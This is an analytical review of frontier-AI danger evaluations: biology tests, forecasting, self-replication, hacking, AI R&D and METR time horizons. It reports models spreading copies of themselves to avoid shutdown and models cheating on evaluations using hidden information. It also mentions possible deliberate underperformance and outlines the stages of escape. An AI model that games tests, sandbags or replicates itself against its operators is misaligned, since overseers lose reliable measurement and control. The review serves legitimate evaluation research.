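On most of the public multiple-choice tests that Ho and Berg reviewed, models scored below human experts in early 2023 and clearly above them by mid-2025. Two of the three most common tests were largely saturated, while the VCT was not yet. Such tests become saturated quickly partly because a fixed question set never gets harder and the facts it covers are often in models' training data. Multiple choice also lets a model rule out wrong answers without knowing the right one.

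Ho and Berg add that outsiders seldom know how one company's model performs on another company's tests, except on public benchmarks that are already saturated. Outsiders can therefore compare companies' models mainly on the tests that distinguish least between them.

Scores can also bunch together well below 100%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the five best models in Reflection's comparison scored between 60% and 61%. The test has 100 questions, so a single question could account for the whole difference. The models may be equally good, but errors in the answer key could also lower all their scores, because correct answers would be marked wrong. SecureBio has noticed a few cases where models consistently give answers that differ from the VCT's official ones.

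Testers can sometimes keep using part of a saturated benchmark. In the RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory, which uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong from weak models. Many tasks no longer gave any information, but a group of harder ones still did, and recent gains were concentrated among them. A tracker could report the score on those questions separately, which would show progress that the overall average hides.

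### What a top score leaves open

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the necessary steps. Ho and Berg similarly consider poor results on biology tests in general reassuring and good ones highly ambiguous. But a low score is reassuring only if the model tried, since refusals and deliberate underperformance also produce low scores.

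Some of what a weapon-maker would need is hard to test with written questions. Laboratory work requires physical skills that people learn by practice, and access to equipment that is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg found that existing tests barely covered either. They doubted that these obstacles are decisive, because virologists do not seem to rank manual skill above other bottlenecks, and many people already have access to suitable laboratories.

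The VCT presents a detailed account of an experiment, but someone without training might never get far enough to describe the problem and use the advice. SecureBio partly accepts this, but answers that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can help a beginner reach the stage where expert advice matters. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* reports that SecureBio's team has also confirmed some AI-written protocols in real laboratories, which is evidence that the written advice can be correct. Only trials with novices can show whether beginners can follow it.

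LAB-Bench is less informative about danger than the VCT because it was not designed to measure dangerous skills. Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could download the correct version of a protocol that ProtocolQA has altered. LABBench2 is harder but still includes no physical laboratory work.

Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The tests had not shown that the model could help an amateur make a weapon, but they could no longer rule it out. A saturated question set can support a precaution without establishing how large the danger is.

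### Contamination and private questions

Developers train language models on huge collections of text, much of it from the web. Once a benchmark's questions and answers are public, people copy them into code repositories, papers and discussions, and those copies may end up in later training data. A model trained on that text can recall an answer instead of working it out.

Developers can search their training text for known test questions and delete the matches, which is called decontamination. Benchmark authors can help by adding a marker string, a long random code that appears nowhere else, to their files. Developers can then exclude any page that contains the code, and outsiders can check whether a model can complete it. If it can, the model was almost certainly trained on the marked files or copies of them. But the marker protects the test only if developers look for it, and it misses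 paraphrases and copies from which someone has removed the code. A model that can't complete the code may therefore still have been trained on the test questions.

A more reliable defence is to keep some questions private. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions from WMDP because they contained sensitive information. They tested two models from 2023 on these questions and found accuracy similar to that on the public ones. Both models predated WMDP's publication, so the result could not reveal contamination, but it does provide a baseline. If newer models did much better on the public questions than on the private ones, leaked answers would be a likely explanation.

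If a private test's answer key contains mistakes, only the few people with access can find them, and everyone else has to trust the score. Li and colleagues made WMDP public partly because they thought private tests were holding back research on reducing misuse.

Keeping the questions private is also only a partial safeguard. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, testers must send the questions there, so they depend on the developer not to keep them for training. Testers can avoid this with open-weight models by running the test on their own machines.

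SecureBio keeps its test questions private but lets selected organisations run the tests, as Reflection did. It also publishes its own results on a dashboard that covers nine companies and more than three years. It tests every model with the same settings, so outsiders can compare the scores.

### Questions about the future

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids leaked answers by asking only about events whose outcomes are unknown when a model submits its forecast. A program generates the set of 1,000 questions and regularly renews it. For comparison, the researchers collected forecasts from experts and members of the public on 200 questions chosen at random.

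The model gives a probability rather than picking an answer. Over N questions, its Brier score is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the forecast probability and oᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% earns 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so a useful forecaster has to score lower than that.

Testers can collect a model's forecasts on the day it comes out, but they must wait weeks or months for the outcomes before they can score them, and by then the developer may have released a successor. Each round also has new questions, which may be easier or harder than the last round's, so a change in the raw score does not necessarily mean that models have become better or worse at forecasting.

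A model may also be able to copy the crowd's forecast even when testers leave it out of the prompt. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that ForecastBench takes questions from public prediction markets, where people bet on events or publish their own probabilities. A model that can search the web may find the crowd's current estimate there.

### Does forecasting measure political strategy?

TakeOverBench uses ForecastBench for its political strategy row. Forecasting is relevant to part of that ability, because a strategist has to judge how rivals, allies and the public are likely to behave, and a model that regularly misjudges this would plan poorly. ForecastBench is also practical for a tracker because its question set is renewed automatically and it includes human scores.

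Many good forecasts require no understanding of politics. *AIA Forecaster* criticises the relevance of some questions in forecasting benchmarks, such as ForecastBench's questions about the ratings of professional chess players. A model could improve its average score by getting better at predicting chess ratings, without learning anything about how coalitions form. Scoring only the political questions would fix this problem, but the result would be noisier because there would be fewer questions.

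A larger gap would remain because strategists try to change events as well as predict them. Suppose a model correctly gives a bill a 20% chance of passing. To get the bill passed, it would also need to know which legislators might change their votes, what each of them wants and how the others would react to an offer. It would have to predict what would happen under different actions and choose between them. ForecastBench tests only predictions of events that the model does nothing to influence.

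A persuasive negotiator who is poor at estimating probabilities could still gain influence. A ForecastBench score, whether high or low, is weak evidence about a model's political skill. A closer test would put a model in a simulated negotiation with several parties and measure whether it achieved its goal. Until TakeOverBench has such a test, "forecasting" would be a more accurate name for the row.

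## Agent tasks in closed environments: self-replication, AI research and hacking

Agent tasks test what a model can do with a computer, whereas forecasts and multiple-choice questions test what it knows. Testers give the model a computer, some tools and a goal, then check whether it reached the goal. These tasks currently distinguish between models better than questions about dangerous knowledge do. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models' scores on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions ranged only from 0.58 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while scores for hacking and for working without human help varied considerably more.

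### How an agent test runs

Testers build an environment, usually one or more simulated computers that they can cut off from the internet, and add whatever the task needs, such as a program with a known flaw. A program called a harness gives the model a written goal and tools, typically a command line and sometimes a web browser. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches its token limit.

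A program then scores the attempt. In many hacking tasks, testers hide a short text called a flag, which the model can read only by breaking in, and the program checks whether the model submitted the right text. In a software task, the program runs the project's own tests on the code the model changed. Longer tasks often have milestones, so a model that doesn't finish still earns credit for the steps it completed.

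Google DeepMind published an early suite of this kind in 2024. Mary Phuong and colleagues tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, hacking, self-proliferation and reasoning about themselves. They reported early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities, and the scores are now only of historical interest.

Many testers now share software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains Inspect, an open-source framework for building and running evaluations. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes Inspect as particularly suitable for tests that involve tools, files and many steps. Inspect keeps detailed logs and makes environments easier to reproduce. But two teams using Inspect can still get different scores for the same model if they choose different prompts, tools or budgets.

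Scores also depend on how testers count repeated attempts. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, each model normally attempted each task ten times. If a model succeeds cᵢ times on task i, its success rate on that task is rᵢ = cᵢ/10, and its score over n tasks is

Score = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ

Other testers count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

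1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 5% of the time on one attempt has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Which figure is relevant depends on how many attempts are possible. An attacker who can retry freely needs only one success, whereas an AI system that must avoid detection may get only one attempt.

The conversion works for a single task but not for a benchmark's average. Suppose a model scores 60% over ten tasks. It might always solve the same six and never solve the other four, so more attempts would not help. Or it might solve each task six times out of ten, so ten attempts at each would almost certainly solve them all.

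Small benchmarks are also noisy. AISI calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the task success rates by the square root of the number of tasks. With 11 tasks and an average of 60%, the standard error is at most about 15 percentage points, when the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others. A ten-point gap between two models on such a test may therefore be due to chance.

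### The same model with a larger budget

AISI measured how much a harness affects performance by spending two weeks improving the one it used for a leading model. Its engineers changed the command-line tool, the instructions and the way the agent organised longer work. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) per attempt, the model's success rate on a development set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

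The better harness also needed far fewer tokens, reaching a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised harness used. If testers had stopped the unoptimised harness at that smaller budget, they would have recorded a score below 25% with the same model and harness. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without its token budget, and even harder to compare with later scores.

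Weak harnesses can also make new models look no better than old ones. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, AISI compared models in a simple harness with the best agents built by outside developers. In late 2024, the better harnesses raised the average success rate by almost 40%. In the past, even the strongest new model in the simple harness did not match the best agent built on the previous generation of models.

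By 2025 the gap had narrowed, and AISI could not say why. Newer models may need less help from a harness, developers may not yet have built good harnesses for them, or SWE-bench may have become too easy to show the difference.

AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do, because it does not give them the largest possible budget, does not always build a custom harness, and often cannot train them further on the task. The trends below are therefore probably closer to a lower bound than to a measurement of the models' full ability.

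### Self-replication: has anyone repeated RepliBench?

RepliBench, which AISI introduced in April 2025, divides self-replication into stages. A model would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), get computing power and the money to pay for it, start a copy of itself on the new machines, and keep that copy running. The benchmark has 86 tasks grouped into 20 evaluations. In some, the model has to pass financial services' identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud provider. All the tasks run in controlled environments and use simplified versions of the real steps.

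AISI reran part of the benchmark in the third quarter of 2025 and published the results that December. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%.

The trend is more reliable than one assembled from scores that different teams published at different times. RepliBench did not exist in 2023, so AISI must have tested the older models on the new tasks later. One known distortion is that, for some models released before 2025, AISI tested later versions but plotted them at the original release date. Early scores may therefore be too high, which would make the real rise steeper than the published one.

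In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there, a difference the average doesn't show. To self-replicate in the real world, a model must complete every stage. If a model's success rates on four stages were 90%, 80%, 40% and 30%, they would average 60%, but the model would complete all four in a single pass only about 9% of the time, assuming the stages were independent (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.09). Retrying would improve its chances, and detection would reduce them.

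AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try to without being told to. A real attempt would require the model to take several actions in sequence without being detected. AISI had found no evidence of models spontaneously attempting this.

AISI has rerun part of RepliBench and published the results, but it does not name the models, so TakeOverBench could not attach the newer results to any of them. AISI's figure of just over 60% is an average of only 11 evaluations, so it is not on the same scale as TakeOverBench's 68% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The lower figure therefore does not show that models have become worse.

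### Two later tests of self-replication

The Shanghai AI Laboratory added a different test in February 2026. In the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the model runs as a service on a cluster, a group of computers that one system manages together. Its instructions are to keep the service continuously available. Meanwhile, an automatic process keeps switching off the service's running copies. The test has four milestones:

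1. The model notices that the number of copies is falling.
2. It decides to counteract this.
3. It starts at least one new copy.
4. It sets up a separate service that the automatic process does not affect.

Liu and colleagues report results for 21 configurations, counting a model with and without extended reasoning as two. Eighteen started a new copy in at least some runs, but only seven reached the fourth milestone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning reached it most often, in 70% of runs, followed by DeepSeek-V3 with 50%. Models commonly failed by repeatedly adding copies to the original service while the automatic process kept removing them. Some also created far more copies than they needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash created more than three copies in 80% of its runs but reached the fourth milestone in only 20%.

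Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the fourth milestone 40% of the time with extended reasoning, compared with 70% without it. This is weak evidence that reasoning makes a model less able to replicate. All the milestone rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten runs per configuration, so the difference may be only three runs.

Liu and colleagues call the fourth milestone an "escape", which is a strong word for what happens. The model already has access to the cluster, and starting a service there is routine work for an administrator. The model does not need to obtain money, steal its weights or hide from anyone. Nobody tells it to copy itself, but it can hardly follow its instructions without doing so. The test gives some evidence that models can manage copies of themselves under pressure, but very little about whether they would do so against their operators' wishes.

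The self-replication results were also older than their publication date suggests. The report lists GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among its models and gives January 31, 2026 as the end of its evaluation period. None of the three appears in the self-replication results, where the newest model is a version of DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025. Those results cover the same 18 models as the July 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. A tracker that dated the scores by the report would have made them look about nine months newer than they were.

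Huang and colleagues tested much newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from the last four months of 2025. They wrote 35 new tasks instead of rerunning RepliBench. In these tasks, a model has to find its files and weights, copy them between machines and get the copy working. A rubric gives credit for the parts that succeed.

Their headline results do not include a separate self-replication score. They average self-replication (R) with the score on SWE-bench Verified (S) to get a score for autonomy, and then average autonomy with hacking (H) and dangerous scientific knowledge (K):

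Autonomy = (R + S)/2

Capability = (Autonomy + H + K)/3

Self-replication makes up only a sixth of the capability score. If a model's self-replication score (R) rose from 0.3 to 0.9, its capability score would rise by 0.1. A model with an autonomy score of 0.6 could be good at programming and poor at replicating, or the reverse. The combined score suits the study's purpose of estimating an overall risk of losing control, but it doesn't show the self-replication score, which anyone tracking that ability would need.

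| Test | Published | Models | Self-replication result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepliBench, as listed by TakeOverBench | April 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released February 2025 | 68% |
| RepliBench, 11 of 20 evaluations, AISI | December 2025 | Unnamed, tested up to the third quarter of 2025 | Two models above 60% |
| Service under threat of shutdown, Liu and colleagues | February 2026 | Released up to May 2025 | Fourth milestone in up to 70% of runs |
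| 35 replication tasks, Huang and colleagues | May 2026 or later | Include proprietary models from September to December 2025 | Combined with software engineering |

These four results cannot form a single trend because their tasks and scoring differ. The most recent score reported separately for a named model comes from the test by Liu and colleagues, which used models that were already old. This is a serious gap because self-replication is one of the abilities most specific to takeover scenarios, and few companies have a commercial reason to advertise it.

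### AI research: competitions and open-ended engineering

OpenAI introduced MLE-bench in October 2024. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build machine-learning systems. The model being tested receives a description of the problem and the data, trains a system and submits its predictions. A program compares the result with the scores of the original competitors. The main figure is the share of competitions in which the model would have won at least a bronze medal.

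In the first results, OpenAI's o1-preview earned a medal in 16.9% of the competitions. By April 2026 the record on TakeOverBench was 61%, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview with a different harness, the PiEvolve agent.

Larger budgets raised scores on MLE-bench. When OpenAI allowed o1-preview eight attempts at each competition and counted the best, the share of competitions in which it won a medal roughly doubled, to 34.1%. More time helped less, raising GPT-4o's share from 8.7% with 24 hours per competition to 11.8% with 100 hours.

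A Kaggle competition leaves out much of what researchers do, such as choosing the question, collecting the data and deciding how to measure success. Most competitions involve making predictions from a fixed dataset, which is quite different from designing a new language model. Contamination is also a risk, because past competitors have published their solutions online. A high score is good evidence of skill in applied machine learning, but weaker evidence that a model could direct a research programme.

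RE-Bench, which METR introduced in November 2024, is closer to work at an AI company. It has seven open-ended engineering problems, such as making a piece of code run faster or training a small model to perform better. METR compared AI agents with 61 human experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The comparison came out differently depending on the time available:

| Total time for each problem | Result |
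|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts scored slightly higher |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

The agents worked quickly and could try many ideas, but people gained more from additional time. The agents outperformed researchers at two hours and fell behind them at 32, so a comparison at only one of those time limits would have been misleading. These results are for models from 2024, and the crossover point of eight hours may have changed since then.

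RE-Bench also doesn't test whether an agent can choose a research question, and its problems have a clear score that the agent can check as it works. It is harder to build a test from a project that lasts months and may give no useful feedback for weeks. METR now uses RE-Bench tasks, along with tasks from other kinds of work, to estimate time horizons.

AISI has its own simplified tests of AI research, and software tasks that it treats as precursors to that research. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of the software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed more than 40%. Because these tasks were well specified, the result is better evidence of skill at the engineering that research depends on than of skill at research itself.

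Studies use "AI R&D" to mean different things, so it helps to check the definition before using their results. Under the heading "uncontrolled AI R&D", Liu and colleagues examine whether agents become less safe as they accumulate memories, reuse tools and modify their own instructions. This is an important question about behaviour, but the results do not measure how good a model is at research. A tracker that put them in the same column as MLE-bench would be comparing unrelated things.

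### Hacking: from single puzzles to networks

Cybench's tasks are separate puzzles from capture-the-flag competitions. They test skills including attacking websites, breaking codes and working out how a program functions without its source code. In April 2026, the best Cybench score listed on TakeOverBench was still Claude Sonnet 4.5's 55%.

Liu and colleagues also used Cybench. The models they tested solved easy and moderately difficult tasks quickly, but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complicated analysis of a program. The models often succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they were poor at finding their own mistakes and changing their approach. This weakness matters for a takeover, in which plans would presumably go wrong very often, but a percentage score does not show it.

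Competition puzzles are also easier than real attacks because the model can rely on there being a flaw to find, and the flag confirms that it has found it. A real system may have no usable flaw, and it has no flag to confirm success.

AISI's own hacking tasks have four levels of difficulty, based on how much experience a person would need. In late 2023, models completed under 9% of the apprentice-level tasks, which require about one to three years of professional experience. By late 2025, the best models completed 50% on average. That year AISI also tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience.

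AISI also measures the same progress by how long the tasks would take an expert. In early 2023, models had a 50% chance of completing hacking tasks that would take an expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, they had the same chance on tasks that would take over an hour. AISI estimated that this length was doubling at least every eight months. It based the task lengths on experts' estimates rather than timed attempts, so they are less certain than the success rates.

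In May 2026 AISI reported that the doubling time had shortened and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends, so extending the December trend into 2026 would have underestimated their capabilities. It also described OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one of the strongest models it had tested on hacking.

Separate tasks cannot show whether a model can carry out a whole attack, so AISI tests this with cyber ranges, networks of computers that imitate a possible target. The range in its December report has nine flags, and each requires the model to find and exploit several weaknesses in sequence. AISI published results for the first three. Models were getting better at the easiest of these, but success rates on the other two remained low.

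Even these results do not measure a complete attack, because AISI reports how models performed on each flag in isolation. A model that can capture three flags separately might still fail to get from the first to the third. The models also date from October 2025 or earlier, before the faster progress that AISI later reported.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory also expanded its benchmark, PACEbench. Liu and colleagues added 17 harder environments to the original 15, for a total of 32. They tested models available up to the end of January 2026, found that these had limited success, and concluded that the threat from advanced autonomous attacks remained low. That conclusion applies only to those models in the harness they used, and they warn that they may not have drawn out the models' full abilities.

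| Test | What the model faces | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 separate puzzles | 55% | Model released September 2025 |
| AISI's hacking tasks | Separate tasks at four levels | 50% at apprentice level, first successes at expert level | 2025 |
| AISI's cyber range | A simulated network with nine flags | Improvement on the easiest of three flags, low success on the other two | 2025 |
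| PACEbench, second version | 32 environments in four scenarios | Limited success | Models available by January 2026 |

Irregular's June 2026 benchmark, in which a model tries to reach a restricted network, continues this move from puzzles to networks. Within weeks, models in an OpenAI evaluation did something similar to a real company's systems. Because these newer tests are harder, a model that scores 20% on a cyber range may be a far better hacker than one that scored 55% on Cybench.

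Some tests labelled as hacking are not agent tasks. Huang and colleagues combine three tests in their hacking score. One has 600 multiple-choice questions, and another has 200 competition-style problems that the model answers in writing. Only the third requires the model to produce working attack code, which a program then runs against a target. A model that knows a lot about security could therefore get a respectable score without being able to carry out much of an attack.

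The difference between tests and real attacks matters because companies use test results to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies' thresholds and finds that many rely solely on capability benchmarks or narrow threat scenarios. OpenAI's highest threshold, for example, concerns attacks on well-defended real systems without human help. Meta's framework describes an automated attack on a well-protected company, but the ability it links to that attack is solving complex capture-the-flag challenges at a professional level. A model could solve those challenges in a closed environment without anyone knowing whether it could carry out the attack.

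### When the task is wrong

Automatic scoring is only as reliable as the program that does it. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from software projects, is a clear example. The model has to find the cause of each problem and change the code, and a problem counts as solved if the new code passes the project's tests.

OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark in February 2026. It examined 138 of the 500 problems, all ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. For instance, a test might require a detail missing from the task description. A model could therefore solve all 500 problems correctly and still lose up to 16 percentage points.

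OpenAI chose problems that models tended to fail, so the share of faulty tests in the rest of the benchmark is probably lower. But the ranking of the leading models depends on these problems.

OpenAI also found contamination, which makes the faulty tests more misleading. A model that has memorized the original solution can reproduce the exact detail a test requires, while a model that works out a different but equally correct solution fails. The highest scores may therefore reflect memorization more than skill, and OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

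Old benchmarks remain in use after such findings. In 2026, Huang and colleagues tested fairly recent models but still based half of their autonomy score on SWE-bench Verified, which the audit had already discredited. Their paper cites a report published almost three months after the audit.

Testers can look for faulty tasks by reading strong models' failed attempts, starting with the problems that all of the models failed. This takes skilled people and a lot of time, and if the tasks are private, only their owner can do it.

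## METR's time horizon: a test series rebuilt as models outgrew it

METR has used the same scale since March 2025 but has replaced much of the test. Because its scores are hours of human work rather than percentages, METR can add longer tasks and continue the same chart. It rebuilt the test in January 2026 and again in November. The January version changed the scores of old models as well as new ones. In June, METR gave one model three time horizons, from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored cheating.

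### From human working times to a horizon

METR takes some of its tasks from RE-Bench, others from a larger collection called HCAST, and the rest from a set of short software tasks. A program can check the result of each task.

METR first measures how long a task takes people. It hires professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. METR then takes the geometric mean of the n successful times, which is the nth root of their product. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

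The model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. For a task that takes a person time t, the curve gives the probability of success as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. The fitting program finds the h and β that best match the results. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two changes the exponent as much as going from eight to sixteen.

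As an example, suppose a model had these success rates (the numbers are invented):

| Human working time | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

The curve that fits them has an h of 120 minutes and a β of about 0.7, so the 50% horizon is two hours. For any other success rate q, the horizon is

t_q = h × 2^(−ln(q/(1−q))/β)

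For a success rate of 80%, ln(0.8/0.2) is about 1.39, so the model's horizon is 120 × 2^(−1.39/0.7), or about 30 minutes. For a success rate of 50%, the same model's horizon is two hours.

The gap can be much wider for real models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5's original horizons as 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon was about the same as for older models, so its record 50% horizon did not mean the model had become more reliable on short tasks.

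Part of this gap may come from the fitted curve. A METR researcher who helped develop the method explains that, with only two parameters, the curve can't fit its top and bottom separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, which can lower the model's 80% horizon even if it does no worse on short tasks.

METR does not report a 99% horizon, although an AI system that had to avoid detection might need that level of reliability. The same researcher estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in well under 1% of them. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and METR would estimate its 99% horizon as zero.

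A time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, though the name also leads people to think it is how long a model can work alone. METR notes that when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on each two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

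### Time Horizon 1.1 changes the old scores

The original version, from March 2025, had about 170 tasks. METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But most of the tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that rapid progress made much longer tasks necessary.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, or were easy to pass by cheating. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to AISI's Inspect.

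METR retested some of the older models, and their horizons changed:

| Model | Original version, minutes | Version 1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

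Most of the new values fall within the old confidence intervals. The new value for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 falls outside its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The two parts of the rebuild could change a model's horizon in opposite directions. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on the old tasks fell from 289 minutes in Vivaria to 270 in Inspect, then rose to 320 in Inspect with the new tasks. Someone who compared the December and January figures without checking the version might have thought the model had improved by 11%.

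The trend changed too, because the early scores fell and the later ones rose. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR had to keep the original scores of pre-2023 models to calculate it.

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the original version. Of the other 19, some were no longer available, some needed major changes to the harness, and others had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. Rebuilding a benchmark therefore works best before developers withdraw the older models.

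The extra tasks made the estimates more precise, but still not very precise. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, compared with 6 of the 14 in the original version.

### A correction and a ceiling

The mistake METR corrected in March 2026 was in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted curve from being extreme. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Fitting choices especially affect the horizons of strong models. If a model solves most of the tasks, its curve falls to 50% only near the longest ones, where few results determine its position. A slightly flatter curve can then add hours to the horizon.

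Claude Opus 4.6 was already near this limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval for the model's horizon of about 12 hours ran from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether this apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. METR's David Rein warned readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

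A METR staff member gives the reason in *i underestimated ai capabilities again*. Of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, testers need plenty of tasks that it usually fails, and METR was running out of them.

The staff member also thought the horizon understated what agents could do on very well-specified projects. Agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, both imperfect, that would take a person weeks or months to write. The staff member expected that by the end of 2026, agents would fail less than half the time on 24-hour tasks.

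Claude Mythos Preview reached METR's 16-hour limit in May. Above that limit, a time horizon estimate depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than on the model's performance.

The 80% horizon stayed within the tasks' range for longer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at four hours for Mythos Preview. A saturated suite can still be useful at a stricter success rate, but both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so an error in one can affect the other.

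### Three horizons for one model

Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR caught an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheating on difficult evaluations by using hidden information. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find runs with cheating, and its reviewers decide whether to change the scores.

In June 2026, METR published three 50% horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which differed in how they scored runs where the model cheated. The horizon was 11 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with those runs left out, and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR did not consider the results robust, and two of the three were far above the 16-hour limit.

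Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if testers leave those attempts out (four of seven), and 70% if cheating counts as success. The 50% horizon can therefore fall below or above 16 hours depending on how testers score cheating. Near the top of the scale, where the curve is fitted to few tasks, a difference this large can change the horizon substantially.

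There is no neutral way to score the cheating. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Leaving such runs out assumes the model would have done as well on them as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard. Counting them as successes overstates its ability to do the intended work, but finding loopholes is also a skill that could help an AI system get around its overseers.

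The highest of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 25 times the lowest. That gap is about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. A tracker that copied only one of the figures could make the model look well ahead of Mythos Preview or behind it, depending on which one it used.

### The November 2026 update

METR published its next major revision on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new task suite, TH2, has tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original, as well as more open-ended ones.

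The reported doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. With Time Horizon 1.1, METR found a doubling time of 131 days measured from 2023 and 89 days measured from 2024. The reported figure falls between these, so it alone is not evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down. The starting date can affect a doubling time more than a new set of tasks does.

The human times for the new long tasks are reportedly estimates rather than measurements, presumably because measuring them is impractical. A 100-hour task takes one person two and a half working weeks, and METR prefers to average several successful attempts. A time horizon based on these tasks therefore depends on someone's judgement of how long the work would take, and an error in that judgement directly affects the score.

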